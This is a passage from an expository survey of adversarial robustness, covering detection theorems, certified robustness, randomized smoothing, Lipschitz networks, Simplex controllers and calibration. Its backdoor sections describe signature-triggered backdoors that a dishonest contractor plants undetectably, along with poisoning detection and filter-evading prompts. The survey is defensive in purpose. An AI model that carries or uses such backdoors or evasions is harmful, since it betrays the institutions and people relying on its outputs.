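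The slowness also leaves a gap in the argument against the 12 detectors. If robust classifiers are easy to build with unlimited computing time, a detector that implies one isn't suspicious. Tramèr can't rule this out, but he gives reasons to doubt it. Nobody currently knows how to use extra computing to make classifiers more robust, and the evidence suggests that the limit is data. Classifiers trained on manipulated examples can already resist every attack on their CIFAR-10 training images, but they fail on new images. The slow classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and it uses unlimited computing only when it classifies an input, which presumably helps less than using it during training.

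Results for methods with a mathematical proof of robustness fit his view. The best provable classifier in his comparison achieved 39% on CIFAR-10 against changes of 4 steps, and the best provable detector 37% against changes of 8 steps.

The theorem is therefore a reason to treat a strong claim for a detector with as much suspicion as the equivalent claim for a classifier, but it doesn't show that detection is impossible. Its proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure of a sticker's size, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, doesn't obey it, so the theorem doesn't cover the stop sign with rectangles stuck to it. In practice, it doesn't cover a referral letter with a hidden instruction either, because the attacker can add as much text as he likes.

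### Detection against mitigation

Tramèr's theorem limits how far an attacker can move an input, but doesn't limit anyone's computing time. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) let the attacker submit any input, but limit both sides' computing time and number of examples.

In a game with three moves, a trainer publishes a model $f$, an attacker replies with an input $x$, and a defender responds. In *defence by detection*, the defender only decides whether to raise a flag, and succeeds if $f(x)$ is correct or it raises a flag. In *defence by mitigation*, the defender also gives its own answer $\hat{y}$, and succeeds if $\hat{y}$ is correct or it raises a flag. In both, the defender must rarely flag natural inputs.

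A classification task has a defence by detection exactly when it has one by mitigation. A defender with a detector can mitigate by answering $f(x)$ and raising the flag whenever the detector does. To detect using a mitigator, the defender raises the flag whenever the mitigator does or its answer $\hat{y}$ differs from $f(x)$. This catches the error when $f(x)$ is wrong and $\hat{y}$ is right, because the two must then differ. Unlike Tramèr's construction, these conversions produce a defence about as fast as the original.

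The second conversion works only because each input has one correct label. If a language model drafts two sound assessments of the same benefit claim, the wording will differ, and a defender who flagged every difference would flag nearly every file. Under strong cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a task with many valid answers where a defender can mitigate attacks but not detect them, which proves that the limitation isn't specific to their method. If the trainer uses $K$ examples, the mitigator needs only on the order of $\sqrt{K}$ new ones, about a thousand for a model trained on a million.

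### Attack or defence

In a version of the paper from October 2026, Gluch and Goldwasser, now with a third author, Struss, rebuilt the theory around two definitions.

- A *transferable attack* is a method of producing inputs that every defender with limited computing gets wrong at a stated rate, while none of these defenders can distinguish them from natural inputs.
- An *adversarial defence* consists of a model and a flagging rule, which the defender publishes before the attack while keeping some random choices private. The model must be accurate on natural inputs. Against every attacker with limited computing, either the model's error rate on the attacker's inputs stays below a stated level, or the rule flags those inputs at a rate that differs from its rate on natural inputs by a stated amount.

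Their main result for classification is that every task that a machine can learn has at least one of the two, provided that one side has roughly the square of the other side's computing. Measure computing by the size of the circuit that does the work. If a learner of size about $\sqrt{S}$ can master a yes-or-no task, there is either an attack of size about $S$ that works against all defenders of size about $\sqrt{S}$, or a defence of size about $S$ that works against all attackers of size about $\sqrt{S}$. A side with a budget of a trillion operations would face opponents with a million. (The result also guarantees this for only half of all problem sizes in the long run, a technical limit that matters little here.)

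The proof treats attack and defence as a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The defender scores for correct labels and for telling attacks from natural inputs. Such a game always has a value, which is the score each side can secure by mixing its strategies at random. Each side also has a nearly optimal mixture of only about $\sqrt{S}$ circuits, each of size about $\sqrt{S}$. The whole mixture therefore has size about $S$, which explains the square. If the value is low, the attacker's mixture is a transferable attack. If the value is high, the defender publishes an ordinary trained model and uses its own mixture to check the model's answers.

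The theorem is less reassuring for defenders than it sounds, because it counts weak defences as successes. A defender succeeds if attacked inputs can be distinguished from natural ones, even if the model gets every attacked input wrong. The required difference can also be tiny. With the constants in the paper's simplified statement and a model that is wrong on 1% of natural inputs, a defence succeeds if the error rate on attacked inputs is below about 25%, or if the flag rates for attacked and natural inputs differ by at least one in 20,000. The difference may go in either direction, so a rule that flags attacked inputs *less* often than natural ones also passes. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss acknowledge that the definition sets no limit on false alarms.

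A hospital's defence would therefore count as successful if its rule flagged 30% of genuine patients and 31% of attacked ones, even if the model mislabelled every attacked patient. A nurse would learn almost nothing from a flag. The stricter 2025 definition of detection required few false alarms and a flag on nearly every attack that the model got wrong.

The theorem also leaves open which alternative a particular task has. Some tasks have an attack, since the three researchers construct one from ordinary public-key encryption. They also show how to add extra fields to the inputs of any task so that an attack exists, without changing the correct labels of natural inputs. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Gluch, Turan and colleagues, 2025) proves an earlier form of the theorem with a third alternative, a hidden watermark in the model. It also shows that simpler tasks, those of bounded VC dimension,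 have a defence against all attackers. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the candidate rules can label in every possible combination. Rules of the form "urgent if the pulse is above $t$" have dimension one, because no such rule can label a pulse of 80 urgent and a pulse of 120 not urgent.

### Tasks with many valid answers

For tasks with many valid answers, the 2026 version constructs a case in which neither side wins at a similar gap in computing. Each question in this artificial task is a stage of a long calculation that nobody can shorten. A valid answer is any stage sufficiently further along, together with a proof that somebody did the work. A model fixed in advance can get only as far as its training compute allowed, so some questions are always just beyond its reach. Encryption hides how far along a question is, so no flagging rule can recognise these questions,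 which rules out a defence in the sense defined above. But a defender who can compute *after* seeing the question can continue the calculation from that stage, using about the square root of the training compute. No attack that uses an amount of compute similar to that used in training fools this defender.

This proves that computing at the time of the answer can give protection that no fixed model gives, at least for one contrived task. The evidence from real systems is mixed, as summarised by Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss. In 2022, Croce and others tested image defences that do extra computation on each input. Under adaptive attack, none of these beat defences fixed in advance. Zaremba and others reported in 2025 that language models resist many kinds of attack better when they reason for longer, with exceptions such as attacks that divert the reasoning. Wu and others found in the same year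 that the benefit depends on hiding the reasoning from the attacker and can reverse if the attacker sees it. In 2026, McDonald and others found that extra reasoning helps mainly on inputs that training had already covered.

Ball and others showed in 2025 that, for specific language models, attackers can write prompts that no input filter running in a reasonable time can distinguish from harmless ones.

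### Backdoors that nobody can find

Gluch and Goldwasser assume that the model's trainer was honest, but an agency that buys its model from a contractor can't be sure of this. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that a dishonest trainer can, in some cases, plant a backdoor that no inspector can detect without breaking standard cryptography. In one construction, the backdoor is triggered only by inputs that carry a valid digital signature, so an inspector who can only send queries to the model would have to forge a signature to trigger it.

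Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, illustrate the danger with a tax authority that outsources the screening of returns. The contractor delivers a model that is 90% accurate, and human auditors look only at the returns it flags. The contractor then sells tax evaders a service that makes small changes to their returns so that the model never flags them. As with any backdoor, the model still does well on the authority's accuracy tests.

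The paper's main point is that the authority may be able to remove such a backdoor without finding it. The paper compares this to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The method comes from an older idea about correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers on a clock face with $n$ hours, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$ reliably, choose a random $u$, use the program to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then use it again to add the two results, so that $u$ cancels out. Each of the three calls has a 15% chance of failing, so this calculation is wrong about 39% of the time, which is worse than calling the program once on $x$ and $y$. But the errors now depend on $u$ instead of on $x$ and $y$. After 101 repetitions with a new $u$ each time, the majority answer is wrong only about 1% of the time, whichever $x$ and $y$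 somebody chose.

The same trick works on a model if the true answers have enough structure. If the right score is close to a linear function of the record, the score for one record can be estimated from the scores for others. The tax authority can then query random returns that are each typical of the population, instead of relying on the model's answer for the suspicious return. A model that is accurate on average is right about most of those random returns. Simpler methods that query slightly altered copies of the suspicious return lack this protection, because the contractor can make the model wrong on all returns close to that one without noticeably lowering its average accuracy.

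Goldwasser and colleagues prove such results when the true scores are close to a linear or polynomial function, and when the true yes-or-no labels are close to, for example, a shallow decision tree. A buyer can directly check anything they assume about the purchased model, but the results also depend on these assumptions about the true answers. Few hospitals could say whether urgency is close to a polynomial in the vital signs. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no method can work for every population. Even when the assumptions hold, the cleaned model can still make ordinary errors, though it is accurate on average and gives essentially the same answers whether or not there was a backdoor.

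### A guarantee for abstaining

An earlier result gives a stronger guarantee for systems that may abstain. According to the 2026 version of Gluch and Goldwasser's paper, Goldwasser and others proved in 2020 that a learner can both make few errors on the inputs it answers and abstain on few natural inputs, even if an attacker with unlimited computing power chooses the test inputs freely. A defender can't meet this standard by flagging every input, or by using a flag that barely distinguishes attacks from natural inputs.

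The guarantee requires the learner to receive a large batch of unlabelled test cases in full before it answers any of them. A benefit agency could perhaps collect a week's claims and process them together, but an emergency department has to sort each patient on arrival. The guarantee also requires the rules that the learner chooses among to have bounded VC dimension. Large neural networks are so flexible that they would probably need an impractical number of examples, so the result fits simple models better than those most vendors now sell.

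### Recent claims of provable detection

Two recent papers claim in their titles that detection is provable. Both contain real theorems, but the assumptions do much of the work.

Kaul and colleagues detect manipulated pictures by comparing two representations of each picture. The first is the set of features that a neural network computes. The second rounds every pixel value up or down to a nearby prime number, with secret bits determining the direction. A manipulated picture should have different neighbours in the first representation but change less in the second, and the detector measures this mismatch. The theory gives an upper bound on the mismatch for clean pictures and a lower bound for attacked ones. If the bounds are far enough apart, a simple threshold separates clean pictures from attacked ones with few errors.

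But nothing ensures that the bounds are far apart. If they overlap, the guaranteed margin is zero, and the theorem shows only that the difference is not negative. The guarantee also assumes a limit on the size of the manipulation and regular behaviour of the network near each picture, and the paper includes the caveat that its results are local. The theorem covers a simple threshold, but the detector in the experiments is a trained classifier that combines six measures of mismatch, some of them at a scale that the proofs do not cover.

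The secret bits may be the most important assumption. Tramèr's reduction does not directly apply to a detector with a secret key, because his slow classifier could search until it found a picture that fools the detector, even though an attacker without the key might never find it. A key could therefore make detection easier than the theorem suggests. It would also make the whole defence depend on keeping the key secret, which is hard if the vendor installs copies of the detector on customers' machines or an employee with access wants to sell it.

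Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, consider poisoning, or tampering with training data, instead. They prove that poisoning leaves a statistical trace if it works, and they give a reasonably fast test for finding that trace. The proof holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power, but it assumes that the data source was clean at some earlier point and that the order of the clean examples does not matter. It does not cover attackers who tamper with the training program's loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors. Under these conditions, the theorem guarantees only that the test does better than guessing. In experiments the test did much better than guessing and roughly matched the best existing method. On a set of traffic signs, it missed 1.2 percentage points more of the poison than that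 method, but its false alarm rate was 0.4 points lower.

This doesn't contradict the proof that some backdoors are undetectable. Esfandiari's team has the training data and something clean to compare it with, whereas the tax authority has only a finished model from a contractor. An agency moves closer to the team's position if it insists on receiving the training data and keeps a clean copy from before the contractor had access to it.

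### What an imperfect detector is good for

Even a detector that adaptive attackers often evade can be worth having, because it makes attacks take more effort and records failed attempts. Suppose it catches 80% of an adaptive attacker's attempts. The attacker then needs five attempts on average for each success, and four of them are flagged. This matters little to somebody with unlimited anonymous attempts, but a benefit claimant who has to give a name and address each time may be investigated after the first flag. The detector only has to make an attack harder than the attacker's next best option, or more trouble than the prize is worth.

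A weaker detector can still expose a large campaign. If it catches only 5% of attacks, and its chance of catching each one is independent of the others, a fraudster who submits 100 altered claims has a 0.6% chance of raising no flag. But a fraudster who has found one alteration that gets through can use it 100 times, and the detector may then flag none of the claims.

Investigators also have to find the attack in the record. The hospital had 999 false alarms in its quiet year, so five real flags among them would look like ordinary variation. Those flags are useful only if investigators look for what flagged cases have in common, such as letters from the same clinic.

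How well a detector withstands informed attackers depends largely on where they can test their attacks. Anyone with a copy of the detector can do this privately, at no risk and without leaving a record, as attackers could with the antivirus product that Raff and colleagues examined. A hospital gets more protection from the same detector if it runs the detector only on its own servers, logs every query, and limits how many times each sender can try.

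## What can be proved about a single output?

How well a detector works depends on which attacks people try against it. A robustness certificate avoids this weakness by proving that the model's output stays the same for every input within a stated distance of the given one, including inputs nobody has thought of. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names two methods as currently the best for the most common measure of distance. One adds random noise to the input, and the other limits how much the model's output can change when the input changes.

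Suppose the imaginary hospital opens a skin clinic, where a model labels photographs of moles "harmless" or "suspicious". Each photograph has 224 by 224 pixels, and each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 1, which makes 150,528 numbers in total. The $\ell_2$ distance between two photographs is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers.

### Randomized smoothing

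Randomized smoothing works with almost any model, because it only requires running the model many times. For one photograph, the procedure is as follows:

1. Make 10,000 copies, and add independent random noise to every colour value in every copy. The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Run the model on all the copies and count the labels. The most frequent label is the answer.
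3. From the counts, calculate $p_A$, a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and $p_B$, an upper bound on the probability that it gets the runner-up.
4. Calculate the radius
$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx 1.28$. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen and others proved that the answer is the same for every photograph closer than $r$ to the original. The proof applies to the whole procedure of adding noise and counting labels, so the clinic has to use the most frequent label and not the model's answer to the original photograph.

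If an attacker changes the photograph by a distance $r$, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by $r$. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much the probabilities of the labels can change. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) gives the bounds. The winner's probability cannot fall below $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma)$, and the runner-up's cannot rise above $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + r/\sigma)$. The answer is guaranteed not to change while the first bound is higher than the second, so setting them equal and solving for $r$ gives the formula.

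Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$ and about 9,090 of the 10,000 copies are classified as "harmless". Allowing for sampling error, the clinic can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.9, so $p_B$ is at most 0.1. The radius is then $0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.64$.

That is a very small change. Spread evenly over the photograph, it alters each colour value by $0.64/\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.0017$, which is less than half a step between the 256 levels of each colour that screens usually show. The certificate does not cover brightening the whole photograph by one step, which is a change of about 1.5, or turning one pixel from black to white, which is a change of 1.7. The label might stay the same in both cases, but there is no proof that it would.

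More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 get the same label, $p_A$ is only about 0.9993 at 99.9% confidence, so with $\sigma = 0.5$ no photograph can have a radius above 1.6. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, try to avoid the trade-off by choosing the noise separately for each photograph. A second smoothed model selects the noise level, which is certified to be the same for all nearby photographs, and the final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii. On ImageNet, their method did better than an earlier one with variable noise at radii of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, but a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 did better than both. The benefit over fixed noise was at a radius of 2, where the fixed noise could certify nothing.

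### Certificates without chance

A smoothing certificate can be wrong if the random sample is misleading. Deterministic certificates have no such risk. The leading kind relies on the constant that limits how much a network's scores can change for a given change in the input, written $K$ in the first section. Mathematicians call it the Lipschitz constant, here $L$. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the resulting radius, which for the $\ell_2$ distance is

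$$r = \frac{F_A(x) - F_B(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L},$$

where $F_A(x)$ and $F_B(x)$ are the two highest scores. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because one change can lower the first score and raise the second at the same time. If the clinic's model has $L=1$ and gives "harmless" 2.0 and "suspicious" 1.1, the radius is again about 0.64, and this time the clinic gets it from one run of the model instead of 10,000.

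A small $L$ is hard to get. The simplest bound on it is the product of the layers' constants. If a network has ten layers and each can triple a change, the bound is $3^{10} = 59{,}049$, and the same two scores give a radius of about 0.00001. Engineers therefore build every layer so that it cannot enlarge a change, usually from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. They also have to train the network to keep its top two scores far apart, because otherwise the certified radius is valid but close to zero.

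This approach doesn't yet suit transformers, the networks behind language models. Their central operation, attention, multiplies parts of the input by one another, so no fixed $L$ exists. Engineers have built substitutes for attention that have a fixed $L$, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of the older convolutional networks.

Until recently, Lipschitz networks were also small. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained one with two billion parameters. Its training updates kept the orthogonal matrices orthogonal, apart from small rounding errors that it corrected at regular intervals. It also replaced convolutions, the usual way of combining neighbouring parts of an image, with an operation that shifts some of the features by one position and so preserves length exactly.

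Hu and colleagues argue that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical uses because its certificates can be wrong up to 0.1% of the time. This objection seems weaker than it sounds. If every noisy copy of a photograph gets the same label, using 30,000 copies instead of 10,000 would reduce the risk from one in a thousand to one in a billion at the same radius, because the number of copies needed grows only logarithmically as the allowed risk shrinks. The computation required to run the model that many times is a stronger objection.

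### The same certificate for a wrong answer

Neither formula uses the true diagnosis. Suppose the model labels two patients' photographs "harmless", both with $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, but the second patient's mole is a melanoma. Both patients get a radius of 0.64. For the second patient, the clinic has proved that its model would also call the melanoma harmless in every slightly altered version of her photograph. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require knowing the truth when the model answers, and that no current method comes close to this.

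A *certified output* is therefore different from *certified accuracy*. Anyone can compute a certificate for a new photograph, but certified accuracy requires labels because it is the share of test cases that are both certified at a given radius and correct. For smoothing on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, Zargarbashi and colleagues report that the method certified 70.1% of the pictures, but only 56.1% were both certified and correct. The other 14% of pictures got a certificate for a wrong label, so one in five certified outputs was wrong.

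Certified accuracy also has the weaknesses of ordinary accuracy. The program from the first section that marks every emergency patient "can wait" never changes its output, so its certified accuracy is 95% at any radius. The figure is also measured on a particular test set. If the clinic buys a new camera, certificates for the new images are still valid, but certified accuracy on those images may be lower.

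Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *DEM*, propose certifying individual outputs "as correct", for use in aircraft. Their method makes small random changes to an input and counts how often the network's label stays the same. If the count is above a threshold, the method accepts the output. Otherwise it sends the case to a human expert. They set the threshold using inputs that the network had classified correctly, along with attacked versions of those inputs. Neither group included ordinary errors. The method would probably accept a melanoma that the network consistently labels "harmless", so "not attacked" would be a more accurate description than "correct". The method is also a statistical detector, not a proof, because random changes can miss the change an attacker would choose.

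### How much can current methods certify?

The table gives results on ImageNet. Sun and colleagues obtained the smoothing results by testing an earlier method by Nicholas Carlini and others, which uses an image generator to remove the noise before classification.

| Method | Certificate | Radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 99.9% confidence | 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% |
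| Smoothing, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 99.9% confidence | 1 | 74.4% | 52.4% |
| LipNeXt | deterministic | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt | deterministic | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At a radius of 1, smoothing certifies more than twice as many correct answers as LipNeXt, the best deterministic method, which itself improved on the previous deterministic result of 14.2% in the LipNeXt comparison. Hu and colleagues point out that smoothing takes so much computation that most tests have used 1,000 pictures or fewer. That leaves an uncertainty of about three percentage points on a figure near 50%, which is much smaller than the gap between smoothing and LipNeXt.

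On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, a version of LipNeXt trained with additional synthetic images is 92.7% accurate without an attack. Its certified accuracy is 81.7% at a radius of 0.14 and 55.8% at 0.42.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much larger gains on CIFAR-10 for a different distance, the sum of the absolute changes. At a radius of 3, its method reaches a certified accuracy of 81%, compared with 29% for the best earlier method, and certification is nearly ten times as fast. Such a large gain is a reason to check the proof carefully. The method calculates the effect of the noise on a simplified, locally linear version of the model, so the result certifies the real model only if somebody has also bounded the difference between the two.

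All of these radii are small. A change of size 1, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 photograph, shifts each colour value by two thirds of one step. So even the best method in the table can guarantee a correct answer for only about half of the images in ImageNet against changes that nobody would see.

### Do certificates make a system more secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that certificates may currently provide more "security theater" than security. Their central point is that an attacked input can also have a certificate. The certificate's radius is a bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different label, though people often describe it as the distance to the nearest successful attack. If an attacker has already changed the label from "suspicious" to "harmless", the certificate applies to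 the wrong label.

This is true, but it matters less if the attacker's reach is known. Suppose the clinic receives a photograph that its model labels "harmless" with a radius of 0.64, and knows that no attacker could have changed it by more than 0.5. Then the original photograph is within the radius and has the same label, so any attack did not change the result. Zargarbashi and colleagues say that certificates are normally used to accept the output if the radius is larger than the attacker's reach, and to abstain otherwise. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds for an attacker with a known limit. The disagreement is about whether an institution can know the limit.

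Often an attacker's changes can't be kept within the certified radius. A claimant who uploads his own documents to a benefit agency can change them as much as he likes, as long as no clerk notices. Attackers can also make changes that are large in $\ell_2$ distance but hard to see. Rotating or shifting a picture, for example, may change nearly every colour value while leaving the picture looking the same. Cullen and colleagues show how much protection a certificate loses when the attacker uses a different measure. If the attacker can change every value by up to some fixed amount, an $\ell_2$ radius $r$ covers amounts only up to $r/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of values. For the clinic's radius of 0.64, this is the 0.0017 calculated above. Researchers have begun to certify text models against a limited number of insertions and deletions, but this doesn't cover a hidden instruction of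 unlimited length.

A certificate can help an attacker, since it shows where not to search. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. The clinic loses little by doing this, because patients have no use for the radius.

Whether smoothing is fast enough depends on the use. Sun and colleagues needed about 14 seconds on one graphics card to certify a small photograph with 10,000 copies. At that rate, a hospital could certify 274 cases a day in just over an hour, and could get each answer sooner by dividing the copies among several cards. The aircraft from the earlier section has about 75 seconds for its whole approach and needs a new answer for every picture, so smoothing would be far too slow. Zargarbashi and colleagues offer a check whose certification step needs only one run of the model, but its guarantee holds only on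 average over many inputs.

A doctor also needs to know whether a radius of 0.64 is large or small. Cullen and colleagues point out that a radius of 2 could be either, depending on the data. All the other genuine photographs might lie within that distance, or none of them might. They want researchers to supply this context. The clinic could, for instance, compare each radius with the distance to the nearest photograph with a different diagnosis, or with the distance between two photographs of the same mole taken a minute apart. If those two photographs are 20 apart, a radius of 0.64 doesn't guarantee that the patient would get the same answer from both.

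Cullen and colleagues also answer two objections. The first is that an incomplete improvement in security is still an improvement. They agree, but expect the word "guarantee" to make users complacent and lead them to neglect other defences. The second is that researchers write for technical readers and aren't responsible for how others understand them. They reply that industries are starting to rely on these models, and that people without the technical background will overestimate what the certificates mean.

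The first objection seems stronger than the paper's reply. A certificate can't make a model's outputs worse, although the training needed for large radii can. Whether users become complacent is an empirical question, and the paper supports its prediction by analogy with privacy guarantees that companies have used as advertising, not with measurements of how people respond to certificates. Either way, the paper is right that an institution should state the distance, the radius and the assumed attacker whenever it mentions a certificate.

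### When can correctness itself be checked?

A certificate compares the model with itself. To check whether an output is right, somebody first has to write down what "right" means, in a specification. *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every input that the specification covers. The emergency department could write, for example:

> For every record with a systolic blood pressure below 80, the output is "urgent".

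A verifier would then try to prove this for all such records at once, including combinations of age, pulse and complaint that no patient has ever had. A *complete* verifier either finds a proof or produces a record that breaks the rule, which the hospital can confirm by running the model on that record. Complete verification can take a lot of computing time. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that it is NP-complete for a common type of network, which means that no known method is fast on all large cases. Faster verifiers use approximations and sometimes return "unknown" for a rule that the network obeys.

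The hospital can enforce a rule this simple without proving anything about the network, by adding a line of ordinary code after the model that changes the output to "urgent" whenever the blood pressure is below 80. A person can check code this short, and it works whatever the network outputs, provided that the recorded blood pressure is correct.

### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

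The *Simplex* design applies the same idea to machines that act continuously. It pairs a complex controller that nobody can verify with a simple one that engineers can verify, and the simple one takes over when the complex one is about to do something unsafe. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for self-driving cars. Lui Sha, who invented Simplex, co-wrote the paper.

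The learned system proposes an action, such as continuing at the present speed. The safety layer checks the proposal against its constraints and allows it if it passes. If it fails, the safety layer sends the constraints back to the learned system, which proposes another action. If that also fails, the safety layer carries out its own safe action. Bansal and colleagues prove that the final action always satisfies the constraints. The proof takes only a few lines because every action either passed the check or came from the safety layer. It requires no assumptions about how the learned system works.

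The difficult part is satisfying the assumptions:

- The check never passes an unsafe action.
- From every state that the car can reach, there is a safe action that leads to another such state.
- The conditions for which engineers designed the safety layer hold at that moment.

To meet the first assumption, the safety layer finds obstacles with a laser scanner and a classical algorithm whose limits engineers can calculate. The layer is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance $x$ if the obstacle is at least $kx + b$ tall, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With invented values of $k = 0.02$ and $b = 0.2$ metres, the guarantee covers an obstacle half a metre tall only within 15 metres. To be sure of not hitting one, the car has to drive slowly enough to stop in that distance.

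The guarantee covers only whether an obstacle exists, not whether it is a child or a cardboard box. In an earlier version, the only safe action was a full stop, so the car sometimes stopped unnecessarily. The new version reduces these stops by letting the safety layer use the learned system's estimate of where the lanes are. Certification standards normally forbid this kind of dependence, but Bansal and colleagues derive conditions under which the obstacle guarantee still holds.

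Simplex works for a car because stopping is usually safe. The triage nurse has no equally safe fallback. Sending every doubtful case straight to a doctor delays other patients who may need the doctor more, and making a doubtful case wait can kill the patient.

### Hard limits

A maximum dose is an even simpler defence. If a model recommends doses of a painkiller, a rule can reject anything above 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. For a 12-kilogram child, the limit is 180 milligrams, and the rule rejects any higher dose even if the model is wrong or has been attacked.

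But the rule accepts 170 milligrams for a child whose damaged liver can tolerate only 60, and it accepts zero for a child in severe pain. The limit also depends on the recorded weight. If a clerk types 120 kilograms instead of 12, the limit becomes 1,800 milligrams. The hospital can add a check of weight against age, which would catch this mistake but not a smaller one. Each limit excludes one kind of disaster, but the model still determines which dose is recommended within the limits.

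### Answers that come with a proof

For some tasks, finding an answer is hard but checking it is easy. A model that plans nurses' shifts can search millions of possible rotas. A short program can then check whether the chosen rota has enough staff on every shift and whether anybody works two nights in a row. If the rota passes, it meets those rules even if the model is unreliable or an attacker controls it.

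Mathematical proofs are the clearest case. Sun and colleagues wrote the proofs of their smoothing theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A reader who trusts the checker doesn't have to trust the people or programs that wrote the proof. The reader still has to decide whether the theorem is the one that matters, because a proof that the label is stable within the radius doesn't show that attackers will stay within it.

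Some administrative decisions have parts that can be checked mechanically. If the law sets a benefit by a formula, an agency can recompute the amount from the claimant's income and rent. If a language model's assessment quotes a doctor's letter, a program can confirm that the quoted sentence is in the letter. Deciding whether the letter shows that the claimant is unable to work still requires judgement.

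Cryptographers can also prove that a particular model produced a given output from a given input, which is easy to confuse with proving that the output is correct. The vendor first publishes a digital fingerprint of its model, then supplies with each output a short proof that the model with that fingerprint produced it. In a *zero-knowledge* version, the proof reveals nothing about the model's parameters. An agency that pays for a large model can use these proofs to check that the vendor isn't secretly running a cheaper one, and a court can use them to show that nobody altered a score afterwards.

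The proof shows only that $y = f(x)$, where $f$ is the vendor's model. The output is correct if $y = \Omega(x)$, where $\Omega(x)$ is the true answer, and the proof does not involve $\Omega$. The hospital could have had a valid cryptographic proof that its model computed 0.04 for the woman with the aching jaw. The dishonest contractor who planted a backdoor in the tax authority's model could also supply a valid proof with every output, because the published fingerprint is that of the backdoored model.

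### Why diagnosis, bail and targeting have no complete specification

A complete specification gives the right output for every possible input. Engineers mostly use machine learning for tasks where nobody can write one. If a hospital could list the right answer for every record, it wouldn't need a model that learns the answers from data.

A patient's record often doesn't determine the diagnosis. Two women can have the same age, pulse, blood pressure and complaint when one is having a heart attack and the other has an upset stomach. No function of those records can give the right diagnosis for both. A blood test may distinguish them, but the triage model didn't have that result. A specification can still cover clear cases, as the rule about very low blood pressure does, but these are mostly the cases in which the nurse needs the least help.

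A judge deciding bail wants to know whether the defendant would miss the trial or commit a crime if released, but if the judge keeps him in jail, nobody will ever find out. Even perfect predictions wouldn't settle the matter, because somebody must still decide how high a risk justifies jailing a person whom no court has convicted. Laws list the factors judges should consider but rarely specify how much weight each one deserves. A program can check that a risk score used the right person's criminal record and that a detention doesn't exceed the legal maximum, but a decision can pass both checks and still be unjust.

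The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, and forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The first requirement depends on facts that the other side may be trying to hide. The second compares lives with military advantage, which have no common unit, and experienced commanders and lawyers can disagree about the same attack. Armed forces can enforce narrower rules, for example by having a program reject any target within 500 metres of a hospital on a protected list. That check is easy to verify, but it won't protect a hospital that moved into a school last week if nobody has updated the list.

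## Can a system say when it is likely to be wrong?

Even when nobody can check an output against a specification, a system can estimate the probability that it is correct, which lets people concentrate on the doubtful cases. This helps only if the probabilities are accurate and most of the system's mistakes are among the cases it marks as doubtful.

### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of all the patients to whom it gives a 0.04 probability of being urgent, 4% turn out to be urgent. Engineers can check this by grouping past patients by score and counting how many in each group were urgent.

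A useless model can be perfectly calibrated. Five in a hundred patients at the imaginary hospital are urgent, so a program that gives every patient a 0.05 probability of being urgent passes the calibration check, but its output doesn't help the nurse tell which patients are urgent.

A better model can have the same weakness on a smaller scale. Suppose 1,000 patients get a score of 0.04 and 40 of them are urgent. They might be 900 people with upset stomachs or toothache, 9 of them urgent, and 100 women with nausea and an aching jaw, 31 of them urgent. The score is calibrated, but the women's risk is 31%, three times the hospital's threshold for "urgent". Statisticians call this error the grouping loss, and *Beyond calibration* (2022) points out that the usual calibration measures leave it out. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) says that a lower limit on the grouping loss can be found, but an upper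 limit is difficult to establish. A hospital may therefore discover that its model lumps unlike patients together, but would find it hard to rule this out.

*Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) shows that calibration for each individual is possible if the forecast is partly random. The guarantee then averages over the forecaster's random choices instead of over patients, which is probably not the kind of guarantee a patient would expect.

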